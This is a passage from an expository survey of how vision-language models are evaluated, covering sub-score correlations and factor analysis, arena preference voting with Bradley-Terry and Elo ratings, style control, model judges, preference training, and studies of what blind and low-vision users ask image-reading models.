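The correlation between two columns measures how closely their scores rise and fall together from model to model. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if there is no such relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Here, reading and charts correlate at 0.98, and counting and position at 0.92. The other four pairs have correlations between 0.00 and 0.30, so two scores would describe these models almost as well as four.

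Factor analysis looks for such groups in larger tables. It assumes that every sub-score depends on a few hidden quantities, called factors, which each model has in different amounts:

sub-score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + ... + remainder

A loading measures how strongly a sub-score depends on a factor. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the table. In the invented example, reading and charts would load on one factor, and counting and position on another. The researcher then names each factor based on the tests that load on it.

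Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, reduce the same information to one figure, the effective number of dimensions. When *k* sub-scores all have the same spread, it is:

effective number = k² / sum of the squared correlations

The sum covers the whole grid of correlations, so each pair counts twice and each sub-score's correlation of 1 with itself counts once. Four identical sub-scores give 16 / 16 = 1, and four uncorrelated ones give 16 / 4 = 4. The invented table gives 16 / 7.9 = 2.0.

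Sha and Zhao's main example, the Open LLM Leaderboard, is text-only. It lists six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 language models, and its effective number is 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, so a six-benchmark average counts nearly the same thing twice. Sha and Zhao recommend using the effective number to spot overlap but warn against reading it as a count of abilities.

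### Answer length and format as hidden factors

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, looked for factors in how training on one task changes scores on others. They took four models from 2023, trained each one further on each of 23 tasks separately, and tested the results on 29 tasks. Together with the scores from before the extra training, this produced 2,784 measurements. They reasoned that two tests probably draw on the same skill if training on one task improves scores on both and training on another lowers both.

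They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest gain that any training task had produced on the same test. A score of 1 is therefore the best result, and a negative score means that the training did harm. The averages below leave out cases where the training and test questions came from the same dataset:

| Typical answer in training | Tests with 1–3 words | Tests with 6–12 words | Tests with over 40 words |
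|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 words | −0.03 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| 6–12 words | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Over 40 words | −0.90 | −0.87 | −0.26 |

On both short-answer and long-answer tests, training on answers of a similar length did by far the least harm. A model that has just learned to write paragraphs will fail a test that requires an exact one-word match, however well it can interpret the picture.

The factor analysis first produced one large factor, on which most captioning and question-answering tasks loaded. Tiong and colleagues interpreted it as general ability and found six more factors after removing its effect. One covered captioning, and another covered spatial reasoning. Two separated reading text from reasoning. The last two mostly separated tasks in which the model writes an answer from tasks in which it picks an option, and versions of the same dataset could fall at opposite ends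 of these factors.

When the team analysed the written and multiple-choice tasks separately, each set gave a similar group of three factors: outside knowledge, reading text, and a mixture of general questions and spatial relations. These factors are better evidence of real skills, because differences in format cannot create them when all the tasks in a set share one format.

Tiong and colleagues advise designers to group tasks by statistics instead of intuition, and to mix answer lengths and formats. A person still has to decide whether a factor is a skill or a side effect of the scoring. Grouping by statistics alone would put OK-VQA with answer options and OK-VQA without them under different skills. The analysis also failed to connect two tasks about *New Yorker* cartoons, choosing the funniest caption and explaining the joke, which the team attributes to their different formats and lengths.

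The factors may also be specific to these models. The team derived factors from three models at a time and used them to reconstruct the fourth model's results. The error was 14.2 for MiniGPT-4 and 16.3 for mPLUG-Owl, but 85.6 for BLIP-2, which was by far the strongest of the four before the extra training.

### How the choice of models changes the result

Suppose each of the five invented models has a smaller version that scores 30 points lower on every sub-score. With all ten models in the table, the correlation between reading and counting rises from 0.00 to 0.63, and the effective number of dimensions falls from 2.0 to 1.4. The skills are as separate as before, but the scores now correlate because each larger model beats its smaller version on both. Real tables contain many model families like this.

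The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign when the sample of models changes. In Sha and Zhao's text-only data, a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark called MuSR correlate at about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, found a similar dependence in capability suites. Using public results for more than 100 vision-language models, they correlated the model rankings from each pair of MMBench skills, separately for the 50 best and 50 worst models overall. Most pairs correlated above 0.6 among the worst 50, but the correlations were noticeably lower among the best 50. SEED-Bench showed the same pattern.

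Their explanation is that weak models are weak at everything and improve at everything together, while strong models have the basics and differ on harder tasks. That is plausible, but the correlations would also fall if the best 50 models were closer together in general ability. Suppose general ability contributes four times as much variance to each sub-score as everything else does. Two sub-scores will then correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. In a group with half the spread in general ability, its variance falls from 4 to 1, so the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, even though the test is the same and the skills are no more distinct.

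Low overlap between scores can also have causes other than a distinct skill. Zhang and colleagues compared four mathematics benchmarks across 37 models and found that MathVista had the lowest agreement with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were about things like general photographs and scientific figures, and its agreement with the other three rose when the team removed the general questions. In MMBench, celebrity recognition scores overlapped little with scores on other skills among the best models, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to its reliance on knowledge. Refusals may also contribute, since GPT-4V declined many questions about celebrities.

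### Reasoning and perception in DatBench

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* reports how scores on the nine skills in DatBench, the suite filtered from 33 datasets, correlate across 26 small models. General question answering correlates at 0.76 with mathematics and 0.90 with charts. A clustering program put those three skills in one group, which the paper calls reasoning, and put text in scenes, spatial reasoning and diagrams in another, which the paper calls perception. Some pairs correlated negatively, such as mathematics and spatial reasoning (−0.19) and grounding and documents (−0.29).

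Joshi and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks such as MMBench and MMMU-Pro mainly test abstract reasoning, and that current training may create a trade-off between perception and reasoning. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.76 would be about 0.53 to 0.89. The interval for the correlation of −0.19 between mathematics and spatial reasoning would be −0.54 to 0.21, so the true correlation could be slightly positive. These intervals are too narrow, because 21 of the 27 models in the wider study belong to two families, Qwen and InternVL.

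The split might also arise partly because some of the models were "thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Relative to the scores of their ordinary counterparts, thinking models' scores were about 37% higher in mathematics and 11% higher on charts, but 54% lower on text in scenes and 48% lower on documents. A sample that mixes the two versions will tend to show mathematics and chart scores rising together while text-reading scores fall. Recalculating the correlations for the ordinary versions alone would show whether the two clusters remain.

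### Subtests from human psychology

VisFactor tests vision-language models on skills that psychologists had already separated in people. It draws on a 1976 kit of short tests, each chosen because factor analysis had linked it to a particular human ability. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, adapted 20 of the kit's 72 subtests. In one, the model has to work out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet of paper. In others, it looks for a shape hidden in a pattern or plans a route on a map.

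Most items require several consistent answers, so random guessing succeeds only 2.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 39 models, at 55.9%, while university students scored 78.8% on a sample of the items.

The 20 subtests belong to ten human factors. If those factors also describe models, subtests of the same factor should correlate more strongly than subtests of different factors:

| Average correlation | Same factor | Different factors |
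|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| After subtracting each model's own average | 0.23 | −0.06 |

The subtraction removes most of the effect of general ability. It also pushes correlations between unrelated scores slightly below zero, to about −1/19, or −0.05, with 20 subtests. The correlation of −0.06 therefore means that practically no relation remained between different factors. The correlation of 0.23 is weak, but it suggests that the human grouping has some validity for models.

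A subtest named after a human skill can still measure something else in a model. In one "associative memory" subtest, models have to recall which number was paired with which picture, and nearly every model got a perfect score. Because the scores barely vary, they correlate with almost nothing else. Huang and colleagues then replaced the everyday pictures with abstract line patterns. With 80 pairs to remember, GPT-4.1 fell from 92.9% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 85.7% to 9.5%. The models evidently relied on being able to name the pictures, so the original subtest measured object recognition at least as much as memory.

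The team also compared VisFactor's total score with published results on 13 other benchmarks, including these six:

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Visual reasoning puzzles | 0.93 |
| MMMU-Pro | College subjects | 0.81 |
| VisualSphinx | Visual logic puzzles | 0.23 |
| GamiBench | Origami folding | 0.22 |
| OCRBench v2 | Reading text | 0.02 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | −0.49 |

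Huang and colleagues take the high correlations as proof that VisFactor measures visual intelligence and the low ones as proof that it measures something new, so almost any result would count in its favour. VisFactor includes paper folding, so its weak correlation with GamiBench is unexpected and could equally be a reason to doubt one of the two tests. Some of the comparisons also include few models, because they depend on scores published in other papers. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.49 would run from −0.86 to 0.20.

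Subtracting a model's own average is a rough way to remove general ability, because the average comes from the same tests. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) compared the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and physical understanding, but estimated each model's general ability from nine other benchmarks that do not target those skills. Removing general ability cut the average correlation among the 12 benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.25. The number of pairs that correlated above 0.5 fell from 34 of 66 to 6.

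Two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks kept most of their correlation. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which both test whether a model can point to a place in a picture, went from 0.86 to 0.80. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which test relations such as position and depth, went from 0.88 to 0.78. EmbSpatial's correlation with ERQA, a test of planning for robots, fell from 0.73 to 0.20. Pairs like the first two probably measure a shared specific skill, while EmbSpatial and ERQA correlated mostly because good models did well on both.

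### Fine-grained recognition

Correlations between sub-scores cannot reveal a skill that the suite never tests. Fine-grained recognition, which means telling apart things that look alike, such as dog breeds or mushroom species, may be one such skill. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* that existing benchmarks rarely test it. They built a benchmark of 1.01 million questions from 13 specialist datasets and found that vision-language models still do worse than systems designed for fine-grained tasks.

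In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested how well general benchmark scores predict fine-grained image classification. They turned pictures from four established collections, covering flowers, pets, food and the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, into questions with five options. The four wrong options were the incorrect answers that an image-matching model rated as the best fit for each picture. They then compared 15 models' scores on these questions with the same models' averages on eight general benchmarks, including MMMU and MM-Vet.

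CogVLM-Chat and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B both averaged about 48% on the general benchmarks, but on the fine-grained questions CogVLM-Chat scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT 58.1%. The general averages would not have helped someone choose between them for identifying plants. One pair can't show how weakly the two kinds of score are related across all models, but Ghosh and colleagues also report large differences among other models with similar general scores.

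Besides measuring correlations, they changed one part of a model at a time, starting from LLaVA-1.5. In these experiments, the general score is the average of MMMU, MMBench and MMStar.

| Change | Fine-grained score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Better language model | +7.5 | about +7.5 |
| Better vision encoder, with initial training on captions | +4.5 | +1.2 |
| Better vision encoder, without that training | +2.8 | −2.5 |

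These results are stronger evidence of separate skills than a correlation, because the team knew what had changed. They also show why correlations depend so much on which models are sampled. Fine-grained and general scores would rise together and look like one skill among models that differ mainly in their language models, but would diverge among models that differ mainly in their vision encoders. Ghosh and colleagues note that most of the models they tested used the same encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, so a table of existing models may make visual skills look less distinct than they are.

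The encoder already had some of the ability that the full model lacked. On the same five-option questions, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 86.7% by matching pictures directly to labels, while Molmo, a vision-language model built on it, scored 68.4%. Similarly, in BlindTest, simple classifiers could solve tasks from an encoder's output when the full model could not.

### Reasons to keep overlapping sub-scores

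Suite designers can reply that sub-scores often overlap because skills depend on one another. *Redundancy Principles*, whose co-author Haodong Duan also worked on MMBench, accepts that some overlap is unavoidable when a task needs several basic skills at once. Reading a chart requires reading text, so scores for the two should correlate. Zhang and colleagues add that results from a benchmark meant to represent a whole field should correlate with those from other benchmarks in that field, and that only a specialised test should aim for low overlap.

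A correlation also ignores the level of the scores. Two sub-scores could rank 50 models in the same order even if every model scored about 90% on one and about 30% on the other, and a buyer would want to know both figures. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between rankings and scores when they deleted items at random from 18 benchmarks. Half of the items were usually enough to reproduce the ranking of the models almost exactly, but predicting the models' actual scores to a similar standard took more than 90% of them.

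Overlapping sub-scores are also useful for finding faults. If reading and chart scores normally rise together, a new version of a model that improves on one and drops on the other probably has a specific new problem, perhaps in how it shrinks large images. In DatBench, a small model called R-4B had the highest mathematics score of all, 43.4%, and the lowest spatial score, 11.4%. Its developers could use that information regardless of how the two skills correlate across other models.

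Overlap is a bigger problem in an average, where it gives extra weight to whatever the suite tests twice. Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of their two pairs of near-duplicate sub-scores into a single score and recalculated the overall ranking. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by at least three places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places, and the robotics model MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine. A suite can avoid this by publishing both sub-scores but counting them once in the average. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present their merged ranking as the correct one, since merging is also a choice about weights. A company whose robot often has to point at objects might prefer the original ranking.

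## Asking people which answers they prefer

The designers of a capability suite choose its questions, its reference answers and the weights in its average. With preference votes, users make those choices instead. On a voting site, often called an arena, a user uploads an image and asks about it, and two vision-language models answer side by side. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site names the models only after the vote.

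Voting suits requests that have no single right answer, such as explaining a joke or writing a story about a photograph. Users also keep bringing new images, so models are less likely to have trained on them. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 230,000 conversations from the voting site Chatbot Arena, covering February to September 2024. In 30,000 of them, users compared two anonymous models and voted, while the rest are ordinary chats.

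### From votes to a ranking

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arenas use the Bradley-Terry method instead, which gives each model a strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Software finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Most arenas then convert them to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. As *JudgeArena* (2026) explains, this means multiplying each strength by 400 / ln 10, or about 174. With R for the converted rating, the formula becomes:

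P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WILDVISION*, ran a smaller arena and published ratings based on about 8,000 votes. GPT-4o had 1235 points and GPT-4V had 1132, which gives:

P(GPT-4o beats GPT-4V) = 1 / (1 + 10^((1132 − 1235) / 400)) = 0.64

GPT-4o won 77% of its battles with GPT-4V, which alone would imply a rating gap of 210 points. But a model's rating reflects its results against all its opponents. Lu and colleagues also split ties evenly between the two models, which brings ratings closer together.

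The method can predict the result between two models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, which is a rating gap of 191 points. If B beats C equally often, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. The prediction fails if people prefer A to B and B to C but also C to A, because a single number for each model can't represent that cycle.

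### Who votes and how far they agree

To check the quality of the votes, Chou and colleagues had doctoral students judge some of the same battles. On a set of 100, users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, leaving out ties, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The sampling margin on each figure is about 9 points, so users may be no less consistent than the experts. Lu and colleagues found that users agreed with two experts at a similar rate, 72.5%.

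Some of this disagreement arises because individuals are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of text answers after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Single votes are therefore noisy, but a ranking based on many votes is steadier. Chou and colleagues' ranking of the models from 516 expert judgements had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from public votes.

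This agreement is evidence that the experts and users have similar preferences. The experts also chose the answers they preferred, so both groups could have been impressed by the same mistakes.

The voters were not selected to represent a wider population. From the languages and topics, Chou and colleagues infer that most of them live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology. The votes come from battles, which contain more captioning, humour and creative writing than ordinary chats on the site, but less homework and coding and fewer diagrams. Chou and colleagues suspect that people who choose ordinary chats are more interested in free help with daily tasks from commercial models.

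Rankings can differ considerably between groups of voters. InternVL2, an open model from China, came eighth in English, fourth in Chinese and fourteenth in Russian. An overall ranking weights these groups by how much each happens to use the site.

### Longer answers and other matters of style

InternVL2 was the highest-rated open model in VisionArena, but Chou and colleagues attribute this largely to the style of its answers. To measure the effect of style, they added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

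P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in strength + g × difference in style))

The software estimates *g* along with the models' strengths. If users often choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, *g* for length rises, and models that write long answers lose the credit they were getting for length.

Length had by far the largest effect of the features measured. Its coefficient was 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.46 for captioning. If two models are equally strong, one extra unit on the paper's standardised length scale raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57% overall, and to 61% for captioning. Without style control, the model with longer answers would appear 47 points stronger overall and 80 points stronger at captioning.

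Captions are probably most affected because models at the time could usually describe a picture's main contents correctly, so users chose between answers on other grounds. Users voted that both answers were bad in 11% of captioning battles, compared with 31% of homework battles.

In a related test of 500 prompts, InternVL2's answers averaged 515 tokens (fragments of text), compared with 316 for GPT-4o and 155 for Claude 3 Haiku. When Chou and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, InternVL2 fell in most categories and Claude 3 Haiku rose.

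Style control can correct too little or too much. The main version adjusts for length, headings, lists and bold text, so a confident tone still counts in a model's favour. It can also remove credit for substance, since a longer caption may win because it includes details the user wanted. A second version also adjusts for the number of people, places and things named in each answer. The coefficient for these names was highest for recognition questions, at 0.25, where an answer that names more things may simply be better. Neither the ranking with style control nor the one without it is the true one, but publishing both lets readers see which models depend on the correction.

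### How far accuracy predicts votes

*Molmo and PixMo* (2024), the paper on the Molmo family of open models, compares accuracy and preference unusually directly. It lists 27 models' average scores on 11 benchmarks, including VQA v2 and MMMU, beside their Elo ratings. The ratings come from a separate study in which about 870 people made more than 325,000 comparisons of the models' answers to 15,000 requests.

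| Model | Benchmark average | Rank by average | Elo rating | Rank by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | 81.2 | 1 | 1077 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.4 | 2 | 1037 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 3 | 1079 | 1 |
| InternVL2-76B | 77.1 | 6 | 1018 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2V-90B | 74.5 | 11 | 1063 | 5 |
| MolmoE-1B | 68.6 | 18 | 1032 | 13 |

The Molmo team concludes that benchmark accuracy and human preference broadly agree, with Qwen2-VL as the exception. The published figures support the broad agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across all 27 models. But InternVL2-76B is also an exception. It ranks ten places lower on preference than on accuracy, the same drop as Qwen2-VL-72B, and people preferred the much smaller MolmoE-1B to it. Among the ten models with the highest average accuracy, the correlation is only 0.43, so accuracy is a poor guide to which of the best models people will like most,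 even though it is a good guide to which models they will dislike.

The Molmo team also retrained one of its models on different data, which is stronger evidence because the rest of the model stayed the same. A version trained only on academic datasets, most of which have very short answers, averaged 72.5 on the benchmarks, 4.4 points below the standard version. People preferred it to the standard version 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a version trained without any academic datasets. Learning to answer benchmark questions evidently did little to teach the model how people want it to reply.

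The choice of requests also affects the votes. Molmo-72B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its developers' study but ranked below it on Chatbot Arena. The developers think this is probably because their own set included many requests to count things or describe images, which Molmo does well.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found similar results for video, using over 105,000 ratings of 21 models' answers. The rank correlation between average accuracy and Elo, calculated from its published figures, is 0.87. GPT-5 had an average accuracy of 70.6, compared with 65.0 for GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini had the higher Elo rating, 1076 to 1031, which implies that people would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini was also better at describing videos, scoring 56.6 to GPT-5's 50.1 on the study's captioning measure. The team favoured open-ended questions over straightforward ones,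 so skill at description, which counts for little in the accuracy average, may have counted for more in the votes.

Benchmarks can rank models more as voters do if their tasks resemble what people ask. *MixEval-X* (2024) matched its mix of tasks to real requests and reports rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 with two voting leaderboards. Much of the usual gap between accuracy and preference may therefore come from the choice of benchmark questions.

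Stricter scoring might help too. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks detailed captions against lists of facts and gives no credit to a caption that fails on any essential one. Its scores put five models in the same order as Vision Arena's votes, with a Pearson correlation of 0.92. This suggests that voters reward accurate captions, but with only five models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.18 to 0.99. The models also range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so almost any sensible test would get much of the order right.

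### Judge models in place of voters

Many developers use a judge model to choose between two answers, because collecting enough votes to rank a new model takes days or weeks. This judge predicts which answer people would prefer, unlike a judge that checks answers against a reference.

Lu and colleagues took 500 requests from their arena and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of Claude 3 Sonnet. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their arena's ratings, higher than that of MM-Vet, MMMU or MMStar. Chou and colleagues built a similar test from VisionArena, with GPT-4 Turbo as the fixed opponent. For 16 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, compared with 0.80 for the test by Lu and colleagues. Each test best predicted the rankings of the arena that had supplied its questions, so a judge's ranking may not hold for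 other users.

Model judges agree with people much less about single answers than about averages over hundreds of answers, where many of the disagreements cancel out. When Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4V's choices with people's votes, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.56 for comparisons with a winner and 0.34 when ties and "both bad" votes were included.

Averaging many judgements does not remove a bias they all share. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of written stories, people chose DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 over its V3 model 42.9% of the time on average, while the AI judge favoured R1 in 75–95% of comparisons on nearly every quality it rated. Human reviewers in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) accepted 83% of a GPT judge's scores but noticed that it scored fluent answers slightly too high.

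The order of the answers can also affect which one a judge prefers. *CodeHOI* (2026), which compares computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, found that current judges changed their preference in 11.7–20% of pairs when the order was reversed. Chou and colleagues run each comparison in both orders to guard against this.

For text answers, *JudgeArena* measured how much ratings change when a judge replaces human voters. Across 20 models, the average error was 54 points, enough to change the predicted split of wins between two evenly matched models from 50–50 to 58–42. Many models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard are separated by less than that. In the Molmo study, for example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 10 points apart.

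Some Elo ratings are based on a model's judgements rather than people's votes. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) ranks its own 7-billion-parameter model first among open models for user experience. The requests came from real users, but GPT-4o judged the answers.

### Training models to be preferred

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *OmniAlign-V*, looked at why open models that matched GPT-4o on many accuracy tests gave less appealing answers to open-ended questions. They suspected that training on images had damaged the underlying language models, so they ran text-only preference tests. On ArenaHard, where a judge compares answers with GPT-4's, the language model InternLM2.5-7B scored 27.06, while InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model built on that family, scored 4.65.

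InternVL2's developers may have changed other things too, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own vision-language model from InternLM2.5-7B on a standard set of visual questions and answers. It scored 4.93. The paper reports the original language model's score as 27.06 in one place and 19.1 in another, but the drop is steep from either figure.

The obvious remedy was to include better text conversations in the visual training. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 40,000 old text examples with newer ones, the win rate against GPT-3.5 on ArenaHard rose from 21.6% to between 44.6% and 55.7%, depending on the source of the new text. On WildVision's image questions, however, the win rate fell from 18.4% to 16.8%, and accuracy on MM-Vet and MMBench also fell a little. These drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the better text had not made the answers about images more appealing.

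They then created OmniAlign-V, about 200,000 open-ended questions about images with long, detailed answers, most of them by GPT-4o. To measure the effect, they built MM-AlignBench, 252 questions that GPT-4o drafted and people checked. GPT-4o judges each answer against one from Claude 3 Sonnet. The table gives scores after training on the standard data, followed by those after training on a mixture that included OmniAlign-V. The first two columns are win rates, and the others are standard benchmark scores.

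| Model | MM-AlignBench | WildVision | MM-Vet | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, InternLM2.5-7B | 3.6 → 50.0 | 18.4 → 28.2 | 41.2 → 43.5 | 42.6 → 43.3 | 73.6 → 73.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, InternLM2.5-7B | 20.6 → 57.1 | 23.4 → 29.6 | 41.8 → 47.7 | 44.1 → 46.8 | 75.1 → 74.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-32B | 26.6 → 62.3 | 25.2 → 40.2 | 47.7 → 56.9 | 55.2 → 60.7 | 79.3 → 80.6 |

The first model went from losing almost every comparison on MM-AlignBench to winning half of them, while its accuracy on MMMU and MMBench rose by less than a point. Preference can therefore change a lot with almost no change in accuracy. The larger model, however, gained 5.5 points on MMMU, so the new data may have improved more than the style of its answers, although the new mixture was also about a fifth larger than the old one.

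MM-AlignBench probably overstates how much more appealing people would find these models. GPT-4o wrote most of the training answers, drafted the test questions and judged the results, so a model could score higher by learning to write like GPT-4o. The gains were 6 to 15 points on WildVision, whose questions came from users, compared with 36 to 46 on MM-AlignBench.

Zhao and colleagues also trained InternVL2-8B on pairs of better and worse answers derived from the same data. Its win rate rose from 31.4% to 64.7% on MM-AlignBench, their own benchmark, but only from 48.6% to 51.4% on WildVision. The same method helped one of their own models more on WildVision than on MM-AlignBench, so the training did not always favour their benchmark. Human votes on the MM-AlignBench answers would show how much of the improvement is real.

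### When the preferred answer is wrong

People can prefer an answer that is incorrect, unsafe or unhelpful. For example, they may vote for a fluent description of an X-ray that misses a fracture, or against a refusal to identify a stranger in a photograph, although refusing is safer. Chou and colleagues state that their arena measures preference rather than factual accuracy, and they recommend using it alongside tests with objective answers. They also note that it includes few medical requests and few requests from people who need help seeing.

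It is unclear how often voters overlook mistakes. One user asked which line on a transit map connects two stations. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the yellow line, GPT-4o the blue and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the red. None expressed doubt, and all three were wrong. Chou and colleagues found this example among conversations in which the user had rejected both answers, so people do catch some errors. But people often ask because they don't know a subject, and then they may have no way to check the answer. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in some answers and counting how often voters still choose those answers.

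Critics also worry that votes reward flattery, which style control doesn't measure. *PersistBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark, reports evidence against this. Six people rated eight models' responses and tended to prefer the models that were less sycophantic by an automatic measure (correlation −0.88). But the study is small, and reviewers may be less susceptible to flattery than users whose own opinions or photographs a model praises.

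Developers can also tune models to win votes. Chou and colleagues call this "preference hacking" and suspect that some models' long, well-formatted answers are the result, though they add that it is not necessarily bad. Their own training experiment shows how votes and accuracy can part ways. They trained Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 100,000 VisionArena conversations with leading models and compared it with Meta's own chat version:

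| Test | Meta's version | Trained on VisionArena |
|---|---|---|
| WildVision's 500 questions, judged for preference | 47.2 | 56.9 |
| MMMU | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| HallusionBench | 48.6 | 45.2 |

Training on the conversations raised the model's score on the preference test by almost 10 points and lowered its score on college-level questions by nearly 8. Conversation data doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since the same base model scored only 27.9 on MMMU after training on an older set of visual instructions. But a developer who looked only at the preference score would have chosen the version that did worse on the college-level questions.

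## Studying what people use image-reading models for

People who vote in an arena can usually notice an obvious mistake by looking at the picture, but blind people can't check answers about their pictures this way. The 2015 VQA paper named blind people as likely users of the technology, so their questions are a good test of whether a benchmark resembles real use.

### Questions from blind photographers

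From 2011, users of the phone app VizWiz could take a photograph, record a spoken question about it and get an answer, often from a crowdworker. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. Gurari, Li and colleagues turned 31,173 of these questions into a benchmark in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018). They collected ten new answers to each question and scored models by the VQA rule.

The most common question is "What is this?" Fewer than 5% of the questions have a yes/no answer, compared with about 38% in the 2015 data. Many photographs are blurred, dark or badly framed, and some recordings start too late, producing questions such as "oven set to thanks?" For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the annotators said the question could not be answered from the photograph. One user asked what type of pills a picture showed, but the picture was too poor to tell.

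Three leading models of the time, all trained on VQA v2, scored 13–15% on VizWiz, while people scored 75%. The models could give only the 3,000 most common answers in their training data, and just 824 of VizWiz's 3,000 most common answers were among them. Extra training on VizWiz raised one model from 13.4% to 47.5%, but mostly by teaching it when to say "unanswerable". Its accuracy on such questions, which make up 34.6% of the dataset when sorted by answer type, rose from 6.0% to 77.6%:

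gain from unanswerable questions = 0.346 × (77.6 − 6.0) = 24.8 points

This is 73% of the total 34.1-point gain. Declining to answer is useful, because someone who learns that a photograph is too blurred can take another. But on the largest group of questions, whose answers are something other than yes, no or a number, the model's accuracy rose only from 14.3% to 29.4%.

Newer models are much better at naming objects when the photograph is clear. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI to describe images. About two-thirds said they would most often use AI to read a food label or identify an unknown item at home. The most common error they encountered was a missing detail, such as a brand name or an ingredient.

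The team then tested four models on 1,859 product photographs from VizWiz. The best result on clear photographs was 98% of products identified. GPT-4.1 did best on photographs with blur, bad framing, rotation or another flaw, identifying 75% of the products, but only 69% when a photograph had several flaws. A benchmark of clear photographs would therefore understate how many errors a blind person with an imperfect photograph could expect. Some of the flawed photographs may also show harder products, such as cans with curved labels, but the team found in a regression analysis that image quality affected all four models.

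### Two weeks of everyday use

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied what 20 blind and low-vision people asked over two weeks in late 2024. Their app used GPT-4o to describe each photograph in one sentence and then answer questions about it. Participants used it to read letters and medicine labels, check whether food was cooked and look for dropped earphones. One athlete used it while on a treadmill to check that her guide dog was still nearby.

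The opening descriptions contained no false details in 91.8% of entries. Follow-up questions gave the model much more trouble. The researchers judged that 549 of them were answerable from the photograph, and sorted the responses as follows:

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| True but incomplete | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
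| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

The app's answers contained something false 26% of the time (122 of 468), and 46% of the time for questions about text (54 of 118). The mistakes, such as a wrong cooking time or medicine dose, were often hard to notice.

GPT-4o scored 88% on VQA v2 after people corrected the grading, far above the 56.6% in this study. The two figures come from different questions, and participants in this study tended to ask follow-up questions when the first description left out what they needed. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but an evaluator who tested only the opening descriptions would have missed most of the errors these users encountered.

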